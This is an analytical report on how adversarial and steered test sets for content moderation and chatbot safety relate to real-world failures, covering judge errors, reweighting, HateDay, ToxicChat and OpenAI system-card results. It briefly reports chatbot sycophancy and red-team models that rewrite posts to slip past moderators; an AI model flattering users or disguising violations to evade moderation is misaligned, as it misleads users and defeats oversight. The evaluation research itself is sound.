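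Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone would succeed, without any attack. They sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, on a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Chu and colleagues (2024), who wrote the requests, had reported 88% for their most effective attack on the same model with about 50 tries. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a tester should check how often unaltered posts eventually get through before attributing the misses to the generator.

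The same requests fail the validity condition for another reason. Chu and colleagues presented them as violations of AI companies' policies, but Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and found that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were permitted. A model that answers such requests isn't necessarily unsafe.

The judge can also create a difference that doesn't exist. If α is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *u* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, then:

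Expected measured success rate = *t*α + *u*(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if *t* and *u* are 76% and 16% for one system but 90% and 30% for the other. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. In a test that runs in rounds, it makes sense to report them for each round too, because rewriting changes the texts the judge assesses.

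### Blind spots in self-written tests

If the moderation system also sets the labels, the test can't reveal a mistake that the system makes every time, as in the earlier example of the coded insult. In the formula above, *t* and *u* are then both zero, so the measured success rate is 0% whatever the true rate is.

An independent judge solves this problem, but the system may still fail to write the posts it would miss. Suppose 80% of the violations on a platform are of a familiar kind, and the system misses 5% of these. The other 20% use coded language, and the system misses 80% of those.

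| Source of the violating posts | Who labels them | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | Independent judge | 20% |
| The system, which writes no coded posts | Independent judge | 5% |
| The system, which writes both kinds in their natural proportions | The system | 0% |

There is evidence against this argument's assumption that a model can't write what it can't detect. A model rewriting a known violation has the original meaning to work from, while a moderator sees only the disguised result. In Jian and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4 Pro missed most of the posts that an older DeepSeek model had rewritten. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red could defeat nearly all the models it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

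Neither case is a true self-written test, because the writer and the target were different models and the writer learned from the target's responses. GPT-Red's developers acknowledge that it also had less training on attacks against content policies (*GPT-Red*, 2026). Brown and colleagues' forecasting experiment comes closer. Llama-3.1-70B gave some inconsistent answers even to questions it had written itself, so a model can expose some of its own errors.

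These results concern content that the model writing the test could already represent in some way. A model may reliably recognise an insult in its plain form but miss it in disguise, and a self-written test can reveal that weakness. But a model is unlikely to write an insult coined after its training ended. If it can't recognise the word either, only an outside source can add it to the test.

Labels are easier to fix, because a tester can have each case written to fit a label chosen in advance. OpenAI did this when it tested Auto-review, in which a separate model checks certain actions that an AI agent proposes. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra edit records of its employees' agents so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's permission. The edit determined the correct label, so the reviewing model made an error if it approved the action. It generally did well on the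 resulting 180 cases, though somewhat less so when it was unclear whether the user had given permission.

A moderation tester could do the same by having the system insert a violation into a permitted post. If people chose the violations, the test could also include kinds that the system wouldn't have produced on its own. Someone would still need to check that each edit made the post break the policy.

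### What steered tests are good for

An operator who wants to repair a system doesn't need a fair comparison with other systems, because one confirmed miss proves that a fault exists. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise limit their conditions to attack success rates that people might compare, and exempt adversarial testing that serves as an "existence proof".

Steering also finds such faults with far less labeling than random sampling. Hateful threats made up only 0.017% of OpenAI's sampled prompts. If a system missed 10% of them, a random sample would contain about one miss for every 59,000 prompts, and a tester would have to label almost six million prompts to find 100 misses. Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers produced 1,000 misses in each round.

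The resulting set is useful again after the repair. When testing Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that old weaknesses had not returned. If a moderation system's verdicts are partly random, the operator should first run the old version several times on the misses and keep those that recur. Otherwise some faults will seem to disappear without any repair, as a quarter did in the example with system A.

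## Do harder rounds still resemble the failures real users produce?

We learn less about live traffic from a steered test if its later rounds no longer resemble what people post. Fixing the failures found in the test may then leave most real misses and false alarms in place.

### Two views of how moderation fails

On one view, adversarial rounds imitate what determined users already do. A seller whose advertisement is removed has a reason to reword it and post it again, and other sellers can copy whatever works. Jian and colleagues describe malicious users on Chinese platforms as continuously adapting in this way. A few persistent people, who have time to learn what a filter misses, may also cause much of the harm. *PersonaHate* (2026), a paper on a method for generating hate speech, starts from the observation that hateful content is rare and that users with lasting hateful attitudes write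 a large portion of it.

On the same view, some violations matter far more than their frequency suggests. When Markov and colleagues randomly sampled OpenAI's production content, about one item in 400 was sexual content involving minors. A tester who worries most about such content has good reason to make it a larger share of the test set than it is of live traffic.

On the other view, many failures involve no evasion. A moderation system may misread a dialect, flag a slur that members of a group use among themselves, pass a threat that is clear only from the previous message, or work badly in a language with little training data. A test of disguised violations also misses false alarms, since the writer of a permitted post has nothing to disguise. Optimising inputs to beat a classifier may also make them less like ordinary writing. Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers nearly stopped swearing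 once they had a classifier to beat, but many people who post abuse never think about the classifier.

Network security has a similar debate. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns attacks on network intrusion detectors, which researchers often design using the detector's gradients, internal signals that show how to alter an input to change the verdict. Earlier work that the paper cites found no concrete evidence of real intruders doing this, and argued that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the detector. But a platform's filter is easier for outsiders to query than an intrusion detector, because anyone can test it by posting. Users could run a crude adversarial loop by hand, though only data from real platforms can show how many do.

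### A random day on Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured failures on ordinary posts. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled every tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful. The researchers then tested open hate-speech classifiers, two small language models and Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, all of which are now old.

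The main measure was average precision, which summarises a detector's precision over all possible thresholds. It was 87.2% on the short examples in HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because average precision falls as hateful posts become rarer. A detector that ranked posts at random would score about 0.7% on these tweets but about 50% on a test set in which half the posts were hateful.

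Recall under a fixed workload is easier to interpret. If moderators had reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would have found only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English meant 5.1 million in a day. The detectors performed poorly on ordinary posts, though not as poorly as the drop from 87.2% to 9.4% suggests.

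The errors mostly fit the second view. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but didn't attack anyone for belonging to a group. Some high-scoring neutral tweets quoted hate speech to discuss it, and others were replies that made sense only with a message that was missing. Among the hateful tweets that fell outside the top 1%, attacks on political groups were overrepresented in 10 of the 12 samples. Tweets that annotators disagreed on were also more common among them.

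Training data may explain part of this pattern. In two-thirds of the languages and countries, political hatred was much more common on Twitter than in academic datasets. Detectors did better where the targets in those datasets matched the targets of real hatred (correlation 0.76), but the amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. Performance also varied by language, with the best detector for each language averaging 23.1% across five European languages but 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

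Tonneau and colleagues did not count how many of the missed tweets were deliberately disguised, so evasion could account for some of them. They show that other causes were common but do not report the share of misses due to each.

### Real prompts to a chatbot

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 prompts that people had sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023. Of these, 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks, so about three in four toxic prompts made no attempt to trick the chatbot.

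OpenAI's moderation service at the time caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts and 10.5% of the jailbreaks, so it must have caught about 12% of the toxic prompts that weren't jailbreaks. A test made entirely of jailbreaks would have given nearly the right recall for this service but misled readers about why it failed, because most of the prompts it missed were plain requests. Jailbreaks also target the chatbot rather than the filter, so the jailbreak count doesn't show how many users were trying to evade moderation.

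The researchers also trained copies of one small language model on different collections and tested each copy on the real prompts.

| Training data | Precision | Recall on toxic prompts | Recall on jailbreaks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 80.0% | 30.5% |
| Jigsaw (Wikipedia comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% | 28.4% |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with AI systems) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 32.3% | 51.6% |
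| ToxicChat (real chatbot prompts) | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% | 72.1% |

The copy of the model trained on ToxiGen did almost as well on jailbreaks as the copy trained on real prompts, but its F1 score was less than half as high, and four in five of the prompts it flagged were harmless. A test with only adversarial violations would not have shown most of that difference.

Machine authorship alone doesn't explain ToxiGen's low score, because the copy trained on Jigsaw's human-written comments had a slightly lower F1 score still. Users ask chatbots for things, whereas ToxiGen and Jigsaw consist largely of statements, so real text from another setting can be as unrepresentative of chatbot requests as generated text.

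### OpenAI's production data

Markov and colleagues reported a similar mismatch in their moderation study. They trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled production samples. They tested all three on other production content. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, where 1 is perfect.

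| Category | Public examples | With synthetic added | With production added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples raised the score in seven of the eight categories that the team measured and lowered it for graphic violence, while the production samples raised it in all eight. The synthetic examples added 0.023 to the self-harm score, and the production samples added 0.535.

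The two kinds of data can't be compared cleanly because no classifier was trained on public and production examples without the synthetic ones. The synthetic examples also had a partly different purpose. Many paired criticism with identity groups or random objects, to teach the classifier that neither a negative word nor a group's name is hateful by itself. Still, the size of the later gains suggests that the earlier data lacked much of what users wrote. Production items were usually much longer than public examples and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate.

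Adding more synthetic data didn't make up for the difference. When the team generated twice as many synthetic examples as its whole labelled dataset and added them without careful curation, the classifier got worse. The study shows that a classifier can learn a good deal from synthetic violations and still miss much of the real content. It doesn't show that a synthetic test would have ranked classifiers wrongly, because it varied the training data and not the test.

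The team found rare violations more efficiently by letting the current classifier help choose items written entirely by users for labelling. About 40% of the chosen items violated a rule, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

### What people write when they try to fool a model

Adversarial selection can change the content of a test even when people write all of it. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in an experiment reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They showed crowdworkers short Wikipedia passages and asked for questions whose answers appeared in the text. One group earned a bonus for fooling the language model BERT, a second for fooling another model, ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model to fool. Because workers were assigned to groups at random, any systematic difference in the questions must come from the task.

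The researchers trained some models on adversarial questions and others on the same number of ordinary ones. Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests. On one of them, the model RoBERTa answered 21.9% of questions exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. The pattern mostly reversed on 12 other varied datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six.

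The experiment also distinguished between trying to fool a model and succeeding. The table shows the share of answers RoBERTa got exactly right after each of three kinds of training.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | NewsQA (news articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 66.4% | 44.0% |
| Random sample of attempts to fool BERT | 21.3% | 65.4% | 39.5% |
| Only the attempts that fooled BERT | 21.9% | 60.0% | 33.8% |

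Keeping only the successful attempts barely improved the score on the adversarial test and lowered the score on each of the other tests by more than five points. Most adversarial moderation tests also keep only successful attempts, discarding every input that the system catches.

One reason is that workers learned what the model could do and avoided it. In equally large sets, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus stopped asking for them. If a moderation system were good at catching open threats, writers would have the same reason to leave them out, and later rounds would contain few of them, however common they were on the platform.

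These results come from a single round of collecting training data for question answering. Wallace and colleagues' 20-round experiment found that adversarial data can overtake ordinary data if collection continues long enough. Neither experiment measured how well an adversarial test predicts the failures users produce.

### Newer comparisons

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that direct comparisons of simulated and human users in interactive settings were still scarce. Several related comparisons have appeared since, but few concern moderation.

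*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared bullying conversations written by people with 120 generated by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3. All three models reproduced the general structure. Each role, such as bully or victim, contributed roughly the right share of messages, and bullies gave more orders and made more accusations than victims did.

The details were less accurate. Apologies or defences made up 24.7% of messages from the victim's supporters in the human conversations, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4o, 80.7% for Llama and 99.1% for Grok. Human bullies joked in 13.3% of their messages, but Grok's did so in only 3.1%. People also addressed each other more directly, with "you" and its variants making up 7.5% of the human bullies' words, compared with 3.6% to 6.0% in the generated versions. GPT-4o tended to tone the abuse down and Grok to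 exaggerate it, so the choice of generator could make a test easier or harder for reasons unrelated to users.

This comparison used only 10 human conversations, which teenagers had role-played from assigned scenarios. Real bullying could differ from both sets. The study also didn't run a moderation system on the conversations, so the effect of these differences on misses and false alarms is unknown.

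Generated inputs can be easier than human ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks for AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar in style, and lacked realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The tasks did not involve moderation, but a generator with the same flaws might leave out the confused and fragmentary messages that moderation systems also have to judge.

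A small set of results on guardrails, the checks that companies place around language models, suggests the same thing. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) tested models on four custom policies, such as a rule against disclosing employees' locations. For each policy, they used one set of items curated by people and another generated by a model to lie near the boundary between permitted and forbidden. Seven models without special training were more accurate on the generated items in 21 of 28 comparisons across the four policies. On a health policy, GPT-5-mini scored 94% on the generated items and 73% on the human-curated ones.

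The order of the models could also change. GPT-4.1-nano ranked second of the seven on the human-curated health items and fourth on the generated ones. Each set had only 112 to 200 items, so small differences in rank may be noise, and neither set came from live traffic. But the 21-point gap is too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that instructions to write a borderline case don't reliably produce one.

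Real sentences can also vary in ways that templates don't. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services by replacing the name of a dominant group with that of a marginalised one and measuring the change in the hate score. The average change varied more in real sentences than in synthetic ones. The swaps also changed the score more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, so a test containing only violations would miss much of this bias.

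*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found no significant difference between how models reacted to harmful posts from the forum 4chan and to rewritten versions of them. The researchers had uncensored language models rewrite 200 posts, then kept the 184 rewrites that OpenAI's moderation service still flagged. The result is reassuring about close paraphrases, but it has little bearing on harmful posts that moderation fails to flag, because the same service had flagged every original and every rewrite in the comparison.

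A test set can misrepresent real users even if every generated post could pass for a human one, because the set as a whole may repeat a few behaviours and leave out others. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) addresses this problem by clustering user behaviour and comparing how common each cluster is among real and simulated users. The paper concerns user simulation in general, but a moderation tester could compare kinds of violation in the same way.

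Some researchers now try to make generated posts more realistic. *PersonaHate* generates posts using personas inferred from real hateful posts on 4chan's politics board. This ties the text to real speakers, but people on one extreme forum may not write like those who post hatred elsewhere.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) uses the loop structure of adversarial tests, but a round succeeds when the generated queries look more authentic, whether or not they are harder to classify. A second model tries to tell generated queries from real ones, and its explanations guide the next version of the generator's instructions.

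The researchers trained small guardrails on the results and tested them only on real queries to two financial services. On attempts to manipulate the system, the F1 score averaged over safe and unsafe queries was 0.92, compared with 0.86 when the generator had run only once. On off-topic questions, it was 0.66, compared with 0.45. One weakness of the method was that all its real examples were harmless and all its generated ones were harmful, so a model could tell them apart by harm rather than style. The model drifted toward doing this when the researchers let its instructions evolve, so they kept the instructions fixed.

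None of these studies followed one adversarial test through its rounds and compared each round with what users posted later.

### From real posts to rewritten ones

Jian and colleagues start from posts that escaped a platform's moderation, which ties their test to real users more closely than most. But the posts aren't a representative sample of those that escape. The first filter selected for deliberate disguise, which removed plain violations that a platform had overlooked. In every category, one or more common patterns accounted for a large fraction of the raw posts, so the cap on cluster size also reduced the share of the disguises that users relied on most.

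The rewrites have a weaker link to users. Jian and colleagues write that their loop closely mimics how people respond to moderation, but they don't measure how often users revise a blocked post or what they change, and they report no comparison between the rewrites and later user posts. Their human reviewers judged whether a rewrite was still harmful, but not whether a user might write it. Wang and colleagues had asked annotators whether a user might write the disguises they generated. Later researchers couldn't reconstruct users' successive attempts from the dataset either, because the team removed timestamps and user names to protect privacy.

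Two results give indirect evidence, and they conflict. The ranking of the seven leading models hardly changed. The four that missed most of the original posts were in the same order after twelve rounds, and the other three ended within 0.2 points of one another. Someone choosing among these models would have made much the same decision using the real posts, at least for disguised violations.

The ranking of topics changed far more. The table gives average miss rates for three of the ten clusters where the final rewrites were most successful.

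| Cluster | Original posts missed | Attack success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting users through social media | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| Search engine manipulation | 8.0% | 93.8% |
| Promotion of gambling platforms | 0.0% | 85.7% |

In all ten clusters, the models had missed a smaller share of the original posts than the 38.4% average for the whole test. An operator who used the final round to decide what to fix first would therefore start with subjects on which these models already handled real posts comparatively well. That would make sense if users are going to discover similar rewrites, but the original posts are a better guide to what gets through now.

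### How a harder mix can reverse a ranking

A test can mislead even if every item in it is realistic, because harder rounds also change the proportion of each kind of item. In a hypothetical example, violating posts are plain, coded or elaborately disguised. Moderation system A misses 2% of plain posts, 30% of coded ones and 60% of elaborately disguised ones, while system B misses 5%, 20% and 30%. Neither system changes between rounds.

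| Violating posts | Plain | Coded | Elaborate | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 90% | 9% | 1% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Round 1 | 85% | 13% | 2% | 6.8% | 7.45% |
| Round 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 16.2% | 12.0% |
| Round 3 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 45.2% | 24.5% |

A is better on live traffic and in round 1, but B overtakes it in round 2 and has a large lead by round 3. If *p*, *c* and *e* are the shares of plain, coded and elaborate posts, the difference in percentage points is:

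A's miss rate − B's miss rate = −3*p* + 10*c* + 30*e*

A is only slightly better on plain posts, so it comes out ahead overall only when they make up a large majority of the mix. Even if none of the other posts were elaborate, plain posts would have to make up more than about 77% of the total. In live traffic, plain posts put A 2.7 points ahead and the other two kinds of post reduce that lead by 0.9 and 0.3 points, so A is 1.5 points better overall.

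People who worry about rare, severe failures would reject this calculation because it counts every miss equally. If an elaborate violation did more than six times as much harm as either of the others, B would be the better choice on live traffic too. An operator could reasonably decide that it does. But choosing B because of its round 3 score would imply a much more extreme weighting, which nobody chose deliberately. Elaborate posts are 60 times as common in round 3 as in live traffic, and plain posts are one-ninth as common. Using the round 3 score therefore amounts to counting a missed elaborate post as 540 times as serious as a missed plain one.

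### Reweighting the test to match live traffic

A tester who knows the proportions in live traffic can undo the change in the mix. Each item receives a weight equal to its kind's share of violating posts in live traffic divided by its share of the test. For 1,000 items in the round 3 mix, the calculation is:

| Kind | Items | Weight | A's misses | A's misses, weighted | B's misses | B's misses, weighted |
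|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 5 | 45 |
| Coded | 300 | 0.3 | 90 | 27 | 60 | 18 |
| Elaborate | 600 | 1/60 | 360 | 6 | 180 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 452 | 51 | 245 | 66 |

The weighted totals give miss rates of 5.1% and 6.6%, as in live traffic. But the result now depends heavily on the 100 plain items. A common approximation for the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted items that would carry about the same information, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

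1,000² / (100 × 9² + 300 × 0.3² + 600 × (1/60)²) ≈ 123

So the 1,000 items have an effective sample size of about 123, which may be too small to distinguish A from B. If A had missed four plain posts instead of two, its estimated miss rate would have been 6.9% instead of 5.1%, and it would have appeared worse than B. The 600 elaborate items took most of the effort to produce but contribute only 0.6 percentage points to A's estimate.

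Reweighting also assumes that each kind of post is as difficult in the test as in live traffic. Suppose a generator has made the coded posts harder over three rounds, and A misses 30% of those but only 15% of the coded posts that users write. A's true miss rate would be 3.75%, but the reweighted test would give 5.1%, because reweighting corrects the proportion of each kind of post but not its difficulty.

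The correct labels also have to stay the same. Kaushik and colleagues note that researchers usually assume this without stating it, and warn that the assumption often fails. Under this assumption, called covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the correct answer to each input doesn't change. A shopping site and an esports chat can have different rules on insults, so weights calculated for one can't make the test valid for the other.

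Finally, reweighting cannot account for a kind of failure that the test lacks. Suppose 5% of violating posts are in a language the test leaves out, and A misses half of those. If the earlier figures hold for the other 95%, A's real miss rate is about 7.3%, but the reweighted test would still give 5.1%.

Tests that people write can also have few or no examples of some kinds of violation. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,872 items that staff at the games company Roblox collected by simulating attacks on a language model. The company's policy has 25 categories. The published breakdown has five examples of cheating and scams, one of intellectual property violations, and none of religious content, promotional offers or harmful behaviour off the platform. With only one example, the measured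 miss rate for intellectual property violations can only be 0% or 100%, even if a tester gives that example more weight. The test can't measure a miss rate for the three empty categories.

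## How do AI companies report results on deliberately hard sets?

Reweighting a test cannot add kinds of failure that the test lacks, but a company with a popular service can find more kinds in its own traffic. Since 2025, OpenAI has drawn on real conversations for its hardest safety tests. It publishes the results in system cards (reports on a model's safety testing), alongside results on prompts from staff, outside testers and language models.

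### From a saturated set to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI long tested its chat models on a standard set of requests for prohibited content, such as hateful text or illicit advice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports that a model that browses the web and carries out tasks scored 100% in six of the set's eight categories and at least 98.8% in the other two. The score is the share of replies that a grading model labels safe. OpenAI concluded that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes, and planned to stop publishing it.

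Its replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations that resemble those on OpenAI's live services. They cover several languages and usually run over many turns, and OpenAI deliberately made them harder. The table compares the agent with o3, an earlier reasoning model, on five of the 11 categories.

| Category | Agent, standard set | Agent, Production Benchmarks | o3, Production Benchmarks |
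|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 100% | 85.4% | 77.9% |
| Illicit advice, nonviolent | 100% | 82.6% | 73.9% |
| Illicit advice, violent | 100% | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| Threatening harassment | not listed | 80.3% | 67.2% |
| Extremism | not listed | 98.9% | 92.0% |

The two models were level on the standard set, but the agent did better in all 11 categories of the new one, by about 8 points on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported the same pattern a month later for two downloadable models. Both were generally within one or two points of the company's o4-mini on the standard set and tended to score significantly higher on Production Benchmarks.

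A test can be adversarial without being hard. OpenAI also inserted known jailbreaks into requests for prohibited content, and the agent responded safely to between 98.7% and 99.6% of them, depending on the category. Models have had time to learn published jailbreaks. Long, ambiguous conversations modelled on real use caused far more failures. This fits the view that many failures involve no deliberate evasion, although some of those conversations may have included it.

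Harder sets can reveal that a new model is worse than its predecessor in some categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster of the two main models did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the exploitative outputs and found that the violations were of low severity. They could not have learned this from the score alone, which counts every violation equally.

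All of these scores measure a chatbot's replies rather than a moderation system's decisions. OpenAI runs Production Benchmarks without the separate safeguards it uses in deployment. However, the way it selects the conversations raises the same validity question as a hard moderation test.

### Real conversations, chosen because they went wrong

Google's testing guide separates sets that mirror expected content from sets meant to cause failures. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks combine the two. In 2025, OpenAI called the conversations in them "representative of production data". In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI described them more precisely as representative of "challenging examples from production data", built around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

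Because the conversations are real, the test is more likely to include the vocabulary, confusion and slow build-up of actual requests. But selecting hard conversations makes failures far more common than in live traffic. It also leaves out most of the conversations that older models handled correctly, and a new model may fail on some of those.

Suppose an old model handles a million conversations and gives a bad reply in 1,000 of them, a failure rate of 0.10%. The company turns those 1,000 into a test, and a new model handles 900 of them well, for a score of 90%. The new model's failure rate on the full million also depends on how it handles the other 999,000 conversations, which the test leaves out.

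| New model's failures | If it fails on 1 in 10,000 of the rest | If it fails on 1 in 1,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| In the 1,000 test conversations | 100 | 100 |
| In the other 999,000 | about 100 | 999 |
| Failure rate on all conversations | 0.02% | 0.11% |

A new model that scores 90% could be five times better than the old one or slightly worse. The score does show that the new model correctly handles 900 of the 1,000 known failures and still fails on the other 100.

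The comparison favours the new model because, as with systems A and B, the items were chosen based on an older model's mistakes. This may explain some of the agent's lead over o3, although the 2025 card doesn't identify which models' failures were used to build the set.

OpenAI once published measurements of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, from both a fixed test set and live traffic. On the fixed set, which contained realistic messages that might provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the faster GPT-5 model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In random samples of replies to real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The fixed set predicted the size of the improvement quite well. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one behaviour and one pair of models. OpenAI also published only the relative change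 in live traffic, so the comparison doesn't show whether the set could predict how common sycophancy was.

### Testing a moderator on its own product's images

Image generators give a closer view of moderation, because the same product makes the picture and decides whether to show it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports such a test in four steps:

1. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce prohibited images in every category it tracks, including violence and sexual content.
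2. The image model responded to the prompts.
3. A grading model judged each image ten times, and the consensus became the label.
4. OpenAI checked whether two layers of the moderation system, one for prompts and one for images, would have stopped each violating image. An image counted as caught if either layer would have stopped it.

The company ran the test in instant mode and in thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before it draws.

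| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Misses as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

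On recall alone, moderation looks much worse in thinking mode, where it missed one violating image in eight instead of one in 25. Yet almost the same share of all images would have reached the user in violation of the policy. If *v* is the share of generated images that break the policy and *r* is the moderation system's recall, then:

Share of images that are violating and shown = *v* × (1 − *r*)

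Thinking mode's *v* was less than a third of instant mode's, but its miss rate was about three times as high, so the product of the two was nearly the same in both modes. Users care about that product, but an engineer deciding whether to work on the generator or the moderator needs both numbers.

Violating images that the image layer missed were only slightly more likely than violating images overall to get past the prompt layer. In instant mode, the prompt layer would have stopped 60 of the 87 images that the image layer missed (69%), compared with 77% of all violating images. In thinking mode, it would have stopped 49 of 107 (46%), compared with 48% overall. This may be because the prompt layer reads the request while the image layer examines the picture.

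### Does a safer generator leave harder cases?

OpenAI says thinking mode produced fewer violating images because training made the model tend to turn a harmful request into a safe picture instead of carrying it out or refusing. It does not explain why the moderation layers caught a smaller share of the violating images that remained.

The thinking model may have removed mainly the obvious violations, which the moderator would have caught anyway. The invented figures below assume 1,000 images in each mode and a moderator that catches every obvious violation but only 60% of subtle ones.

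| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious violations | 200 | 45 |
| Subtle violations | 20 | 20 |
| Misses, all subtle | 8 | 8 |
| Recall | 96.4% | 87.7% |
| Misses as a share of all images | 0.8% | 0.8% |

These numbers are close to the real ones, even though the moderator is equally good in both columns. If this is what happened, the safer generator avoided harmful outputs that the moderator was already catching, and the subtle cases still needed attention.

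This reading has some support from the prompt layer, whose recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, apparently on the same pool of prompts. If the pool was the same, the prompts that still led to violating images in thinking mode must have been harder for this layer to recognise, unless thinking mode reworded them before they reached it.

Another possible explanation is that thinking mode can produce pictures with more detail and text, which might be harder for the image layer to judge regardless of the request. Labelling errors could also produce much of the pattern. Suppose the grading model wrongly marked 0.85% of harmless images as violating, and the moderation system correctly let them through. Those errors would account for about 21 of the 27 apparent misses in instant mode and 56 of the 58 in thinking mode. They would lower recall more in thinking mode because it produced many more harmless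 images for each violating one. The grader judged each image ten times, which guards against random errors but not consistent ones. The card reports no human check of these labels, though people could settle whether they are wrong by reviewing the 85 apparent misses.

Repeating the prompts also complicates the comparison. The first run in thinking mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to measure recall more precisely. The 6,944 images came from 3,112 prompts, and because 6,944 is not a multiple of 3,112, some prompts contributed more images than others. A prompt that produces a violating image on every run can account for several of the 464 violating images, and those provide less information than the same number of images from different prompts.

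The gap in recall is too large for this problem to explain. Even if the 464 images carried only as much information as 155 independent ones, the 8.6-point difference would be about three standard errors. The near-identical final rates are less certain. With so few misses, the true rates could differ by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, even before allowing for repeats. There is good evidence that, in thinking mode, moderation caught a smaller share of the images the grader labelled as violating, but it is still an inference that those images were harder.

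### One product, two rates

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, covers two new versions of the image model, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI ran both versions and the earlier Images 2.0 on the same fixed set of adversarial prompts. The last column below is a rough estimate of recall, which assumes that every blocked request would have produced a violating image.

| Version | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown | Estimated recall |
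|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95.3% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93.2% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93.4% |

In April, OpenAI had reported misses of 0.87% and 0.84% for Images 2.0. The September figure is nearly twice as high, but it does not show that the product had become less safe, because a different mix of prompts could explain the increase by itself. Images 2.0 showed a violating image 2.45% of the time on prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, compared with 0.36% on prompts about hate. The grader or the safeguards may also have changed since April.

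OpenAI also doesn't say whether the September baseline used instant or thinking mode. It was probably instant, because about 25% of the prompts led to a violating or blocked image, which is much closer to the 22.0% for instant mode than to the 6.7% for thinking mode.

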